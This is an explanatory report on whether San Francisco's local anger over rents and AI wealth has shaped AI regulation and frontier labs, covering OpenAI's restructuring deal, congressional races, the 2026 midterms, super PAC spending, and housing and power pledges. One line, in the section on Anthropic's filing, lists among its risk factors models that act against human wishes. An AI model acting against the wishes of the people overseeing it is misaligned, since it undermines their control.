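Anger about rent has produced one kind of software law. In 2024 San Francisco became the first US city to ban programs that use landlords' private data to recommend rents. Tenants and prosecutors had accused RealPage, a Texas company, of helping landlords raise rents together. California and New York restricted such pricing tools the next year. This is close to what a backlash theory predicts, with local anger leading to state technology law, and it happened because the software itself seemed to be raising rents. Frontier labs affect rents mainly through their employees'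 money, so tenants who want relief from high rents have no obvious reason to demand AI safety testing.

### The attorney general and OpenAI's restructuring

Local groups came closest to changing a frontier lab by using charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised billions of dollars through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In late 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control, partly so that investors could hold ordinary shares. A charity's assets must keep serving its charitable purpose, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California because it operated there.

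A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, which included the San Francisco Foundation and grew to more than 60 nonprofit, labour and community groups, pressed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's assets. It argued that the public should benefit from the value OpenAI had built as a charity, and wanted the assets transferred to independent nonprofits. Former OpenAI employees and AI researchers campaigned separately, mainly because they feared that investors would put profit ahead of safety. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company.

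In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had decided to after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The two attorneys general, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, announced final terms on 28 October.

- The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It can appoint and remove the company's directors.
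- A safety committee that belongs to the foundation can stop the release of a model.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI committed to staying in California, according to Bonta.

The coalition did not get the independent foundation it asked for, because nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. But the foundation has a very large stake in the company, and it would probably have had less control without pressure from the attorneys general.

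This case fits the idea of a local backlash better than SB 1047 or SB 53 does. San Francisco groups objected to the distribution of AI wealth, an official had the power to act on their objections, and the result included a rule about releasing models. But the safety terms had other causes. In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings had written to OpenAI about the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT, including a California teenager. The coalition's main complaint was about charitable money, and people could support it without blaming OpenAI for higher rents.

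The method is also hard to repeat. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not charities, so Bonta has no similar power over who owns them. OpenAI's promise to stay in California keeps its jobs and tax payments in the state, but it also leaves in place any effect its employees have on San Francisco rents.

### Two authors run for Congress

Pelosi's retirement opened San Francisco's House seat in 2026. Wiener ran for it against Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi endorsed. Both said AI must be regulated but disagreed about how, according to KQED's *San Francisco Is Ground Zero for AI* (2026). The article describes voters' rising concerns about mass job losses, privacy and computer-driven nuclear war. It doesn't list rent among those concerns, although San Francisco rents were up about a quarter from a year earlier when it ran in October.

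Wiener led Connie Chan 57% to 43% in the first count, which covered 29% of the vote (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*). He won the seat, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Wiener wrote California's two best-known AI safety bills, and one of the first bill's most prominent critics had endorsed Chan.

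The result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted stricter AI rules, because both candidates supported regulation. It is even weaker evidence of a housing backlash. Wiener's answer to high rents is to build more homes, while Chan had voted against the city's plan for taller buildings. Wiener first won his state senate seat in 2016 by defeating Jane Kim, the favourite of the city's tenant activists, so his AI bills can't be an indirect result of angry tenants electing him.

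In New York, Bores entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. He campaigned on the RAISE Act and for national safety rules, and an industry-funded campaign group made him its first target. They disagreed about who should regulate AI companies and how strictly, and a voter could take either side without having a view on local AI wealth.

### What the November midterms changed

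Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, gives them 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with some races still undecided. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI's threat to jobs, its effect on children, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. Complaints from communities that host data centers had therefore reached national politics, but San Francisco's complaint about tech money and rent was not among these campaign issues.

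Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI didn't decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll asked about AI and data centers together, so the 56% could include voters who were angry about the economy and also disliked data centers.

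*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) suggests a less direct connection, in which AI touched on issues that did sway voters, including a feeling that government serves the wealthy. That feeling is the nearest thing in the election to a backlash against AI wealth, but it was national, and voters can resent AI billionaires without living near an AI hub.

The most certain effect of the midterms is closer scrutiny, because Democratic committee chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas from January 2027. WilmerHale expects them to ask how frontier labs test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) predicts that AI and data centers will feature in investigations by many committees. An investigation can make a lab disclose embarrassing documents, which may change its behavior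 even if Congress passes no law.

Hashim also expects a strong AI law within months that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. This would go much further than SB 53. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 55 seats Democrats would need five Republicans. President Trump would also have to sign the bill, since overriding a veto would take about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican members of the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, because the Republicans' defeat could make him doubt the advisers who opposed regulation. That is plausible but very hard to predict, and Irwin and colleagues point out that the Democrats won with little agreement on AI.

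### Whether Congress will override the states

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general law preempting state AI laws, so SB 53 remained in force. Industry groups have wanted such a law for years. After Newsom signed SB 53, a software trade association said it showed that Congress should create "a unified, national framework", according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Companies can reasonably argue that following 50 different sets of rules would be expensive, but they would also like to replace strict state rules with weaker federal ones or none.

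The first big attempt to block state AI laws failed in July 2025. The House had approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter version with Senator Ted Cruz. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. She was worried about children online and musicians, whose voices Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. Nashville's music industry may therefore have done as much as anyone in San Francisco to preserve California's power to regulate AI.

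In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. Only Congress, the courts or the state itself can undo a state law, but the order made passing a strict one riskier while New York Governor Kathy Hochul was negotiating over the RAISE Act.

The main bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would set federal rules for frontier labs and limit state laws. If it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Hashim expects the next version to set tougher safety standards and override fewer state laws. States might then keep their laws on children, deepfakes or chatbots even if they could no longer regulate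 how labs test their largest models.

A federal law would apply to every American lab, wherever it moved, but it would give San Francisco's voters less influence. They are about 2% of Californians and only a quarter of 1% of Americans, and from January they will have one new member in the 435-seat House. People who object to data centers are spread over many more districts, including rural ones that Republicans represent, so they have a better chance of getting what they want from Congress.

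## How AI companies have responded to local pressure

Companies can respond to angry residents without waiting for a law, by threatening to leave, paying for election campaigns, offering the residents money, or changing how they build AI. Since 2025, AI companies and their owners have made threats, campaigned and promised a great deal of money, but there is no well-known case in which local opposition changed how a frontier lab trains, tests or releases a model.

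### Telling a response from a coincidence

The timing of an office opening can rule out some explanations for it but can't prove any. If San Francisco raised a business tax in June and an AI company opened an office in Austin in September, the company probably had reasons other than the tax, because companies usually need more than three months to find and fit out an office.

The company's own explanation is also useful, though its motives can distort it. Executives are likely to exaggerate the effects of a tax they want to get rid of, and they may deny having given in to protesters, as Google perhaps did in Berlin. Statements to investors are somewhat more reliable because shareholders can sue over misleading ones.

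The most useful evidence of whether a company was responding to local pressure is usually what it did in places where nobody objected. If it also opened offices in Boston and Denver that year and kept all its San Francisco staff, it was probably just growing.

### Threats to leave California

The closest a frontier lab came to threatening to move was in 2025, when OpenAI needed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving the state if officials obstructed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. About $19 billion of funding was at risk, and Outlook Business reported that investors might withdraw if the restructuring failed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

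Some of the pressure on OpenAI was local, since San Francisco groups belonged to the coalition lobbying Bonta. But the coalition was arguing about charitable assets, and leaving California might not have solved OpenAI's problem. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that ended the dispute, cites a law that also covers out-of-state nonprofits with business or assets in California. OpenAI would have had to move both its staff and its charitable assets out of the state, and Bonta could have contested that. The talk of leaving may still have had some effect, because few California politicians would want to be blamed for losing OpenAI.

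OpenAI has promised to stay in California, but its boards' legal duties under Delaware law take precedence over that promise. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a move. The agreement does not explicitly give him a veto.

OpenAI's property deals suggest that it never expected to move far. In 2023 it subleased nearly 490,000 square feet from Uber in San Francisco's Mission Bay, and a year later it took another 315,000 nearby. In the 2025 agreement, it said it would hire more people and expand its offices in California.

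OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices outside San Francisco, including in New York, London and Tokyo, which have many engineers and business customers. New York and London also have very high rents and well-organised tenants, so the companies probably didn't open offices there to escape a housing backlash.

Rich people can move more easily than companies. Hong reports that six billionaires ended their California residency before 1 January 2026, the date the proposed wealth tax would use to determine residency. The union behind the tax had announced it only in October 2025, so the timing suggests at least some left because of it. But they were only about 3% of the roughly 200 people the tax would have affected, and a few billionaires probably leave in any year.

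The Legislative Analyst's Office expected California to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax as people left or otherwise tried to avoid the wealth tax, which might have raised a one-time total of tens of billions of dollars. The tax was also statewide, and a founder who moves to Florida can keep the company and its staff in San Francisco, where they would still affect rents.

### Campaign money

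The AI industry's largest political campaign began in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network started with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

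Its main rival, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and has three affiliated super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The industry was therefore funding both sides of the debate over regulation. By late June 2026, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups favouring lighter regulation had spent $22 million, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026).

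Leading the Future was reacting to state AI laws. It launched about two months after the US Senate refused to block such laws and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The network said its main goal was to elect candidates from both parties who would support a federal policy and prevent a state-by-state approach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The three Democrats it endorsed that May all said AI needed some regulation. Its stated aims did not include housing or local taxes.

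Its choice of targets fits that explanation. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. These figures come from The Intercept's analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The campaign groups picked Bores because he wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, not because of Manhattan's high rents. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June and said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

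After the New York primary, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost. That record is less impressive than it looks, because a group can win often by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this criticism of both the AI and cryptocurrency industries.

Crypto and AI super PACs did much worse in competitive races. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted 12 such races that had been decided by the day after the November election. Candidates backed by the super PACs had lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

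Most of the money spent on losing campaigns probably came from cryptocurrency companies. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. The Intercept found that just 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. But the AI groups also lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

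Public hostility may explain why Leading the Future held back. Sledge describes the AI groups as changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger at data centers with helping Democrats win important races. A candidate in a district fighting a data center might not want an AI company's help. But the network could also have been saving money for the next Congress, or avoiding a fight with the party that was about to win.

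In this case, communities that host data centers may have changed the industry's campaign tactics but not its goals. Tech billionaires' spending against California's wealth tax is more clearly connected to resentment of the rich, but it protected personal fortunes rather than a lab's freedom to build models.

### The housing pledges of 2019

Before the AI boom, Silicon Valley's largest companies had tried to answer complaints about housing. In 2019, Google and Facebook each pledged $1 billion for housing, and Apple pledged $2.5 billion.

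Much of that was land and loans. Google valued its land at $750 million and said it would have it rezoned so that builders could put at least 15,000 homes there over ten years. It also promised to invest $250 million to help finance affordable housing and to give $50 million in grants. Facebook counted $225 million of land it already owned in Menlo Park. Apple's total included $300 million of land in San Jose, a $1 billion fund to finance affordable housing, and $1 billion to help first-time buyers with mortgages. A company that lends money can get it back, and land zoned for offices may gain value if a city allows homes on it.

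Apple said in 2021 that it had put more than $1 billion of its pledge to work. Google's plan for homes on its own land has gone less well. In November 2023 it ended its agreement with Lendlease, the developer due to build the 15,000 homes, after office demand collapsed and interest rates rose. Google can still find other builders for the rezoned land, but that doesn't help families looking for an apartment in 2026.

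The pledges look like a response to local pressure. Rents were near their peak, San Franciscans had just voted to tax large companies for homeless services, and Google needed San Jose's approval for a huge new campus. But the companies also needed places for their own employees to live. Amazon later made a similar pledge, promising $2 billion in 2021 for affordable housing around Seattle, in Arlington, Virginia, and in Nashville, Tennessee. Seattle had fought Amazon over taxes for years, while Nashville had mostly welcomed it. Amazon was expanding in all three places, so its hiring plans explain the choice better than protests do.

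Anthropic and OpenAI have much more money to offer than most companies their age, but their best-known charitable promises aren't about Bay Area housing. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would come to more than $110 billion at the IPO price, but the pledge doesn't reserve any of it for San Francisco. OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups in July 2025, while Bonta was reviewing its restructuring and local nonprofits were demanding a share of its assets. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted their goodwill. The fund was less than 0.05% of what OpenAI's foundation received that October.

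### Promises to pay for power

Some AI companies have made specific promises to the communities that host their data centers. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data center in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. In January 2026 it promised to ask utilities and regulators to charge it enough to cover the full cost of its electricity. It also promised to stop asking towns to lower its property taxes. OpenAI promised the same month to cover its own energy costs at its Stargate sites.

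Anthropic followed in February, saying it would pay all the costs of grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the part that utilities would normally pass on to other customers. It also promised to add new power supplies and, until those were running, to estimate and cover any increase its demand caused in other people's bills. Anthropic said only that it was exploring what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers, which is a large exception because it gets much of its computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

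In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI signed a similar pledge at the White House. These promises are better evidence than the housing pledges that companies were responding to local pressure, because they address the neighbours' main complaint and came while towns were rejecting projects. The promises cover the whole country, including places where nobody had protested, so the companies were probably responding to the risk of future refusals rather than to any one town.

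Households with high electricity bills can't enforce promises that companies make in press releases, but regulators can make the terms binding by putting them into a utility's rates. Since 2025, Ohio has required new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A data center that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85. Without such a rule, the utility might build lines for 100 megawatts and recover the shortfall from its other customers.

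| Promise or rule | What holds the company to it |
| --- | --- |
| 2019 housing pledges | Reputation, plus any contract for a particular loan or piece of land |
| 2026 promises on power costs | Reputation, until a contract or regulator sets the terms |
| Ohio's minimum power charge | State regulators and the utility's contract |
| OpenAI's California headquarters | An agreement with the attorney general, with exceptions and 21 days' notice |

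### What Anthropic told investors

A company that files to go public must describe the main risks to its business. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing are about risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). These risks include models that act against human wishes, criminals who misuse the models, and a dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic warned that delays in securing energy, water and other services could slow its access to new computing power. It also cited as a risk the growing organised opposition to data center construction, which could target projects linked to the company. *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* (Tiarsmith, 2026) attributes the point about organised opposition to a Wall Street Journal account. CNBC reported that Anthropic had already told bankers and investors in August that hostility to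 AI and data centers would be a key risk.

Anthropic's filing treats the company's views on AI safety as a separate political problem, saying they could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company feared being punished for too much caution, whereas protesters outside its offices accuse it of nearly the opposite.

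Anthropic warned that AI could concentrate money and power within and between countries in ways that erode trust and harm society, a much broader worry than rents in San Francisco's Mission District. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives ten main takeaways from a close reading, on subjects such as finances, computing and control of the company. None concerns San Francisco's rents or taxes. The 94 pages of warnings could still mention city taxes, but it would be hard to call them one of Anthropic's leading concerns.

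Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning doesn't show that a company has changed its behaviour. A missing warning is also weak evidence that the risk is small. Gizmodo points out that SpaceX, which owns xAI, didn't focus on public sentiment about AI when it went public in June. By then, people in Memphis had been fighting xAI's data center for two years.

### Whether labs changed how they build AI

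In Memphis, residents and civil rights groups objected to pollution from dozens of gas turbines that xAI had brought in without permits to power the computers that train its Grok models. In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 of them, with limits on emissions. The company then installed more turbines just across the state line in Mississippi to power a second data center. Opponents won some control over how xAI powered its computers in Memphis, but xAI kept training larger models.

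A shortage of computing capacity could eventually affect what labs release. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes between the capacity Anthropic has under contract and what has permits and power. If local opposition or a slow grid connection delays a project, Anthropic may have to limit how much customers use its models. The analyst also thinks Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it buys from several providers. Limiting customers' use wouldn't necessarily make the models safer, since a lab short of capacity might cut safety research before training.

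OpenAI's agreement with Bonta bears more directly on AI development. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even when it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But the committee's powers date from a September 2024 board resolution, and OpenAI described them in the agreement as existing authority. Local nonprofits and the two attorneys general helped to preserve this safeguard and made it harder to weaken, since OpenAI must tell Bonta in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Critics still found many gaps in the deal, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

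AI safety protesters in San Francisco have asked for far more, a ban on recursive self-improvement, and have not got it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, using AI to build better AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also told investors it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A city can't arrange one because it can't slow down labs in other states or in China.

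Other kinds of pressure have changed what labs do. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about a month later, after adding an age check and a form for Europeans to object to training on their personal data. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company announced parental controls within days and introduced them in September. Given that timing, the lawsuit probably mattered more than the letter the attorneys general sent about young users.

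Anthropic has also accepted embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. It cites concern about AI risk, and safety researchers have wanted independent testing for years. Italy's regulator could block a product, the parents could sue, and the researchers had allies on Anthropic's staff, but San Francisco tenants who complain about rent have none of these advantages.

Even a government with far more power than a city can fail to change an AI company's policy. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Eight months later Anthropic was still fighting that label in court, and it warned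 investors that it could lose customers over the dispute however the courts ruled.
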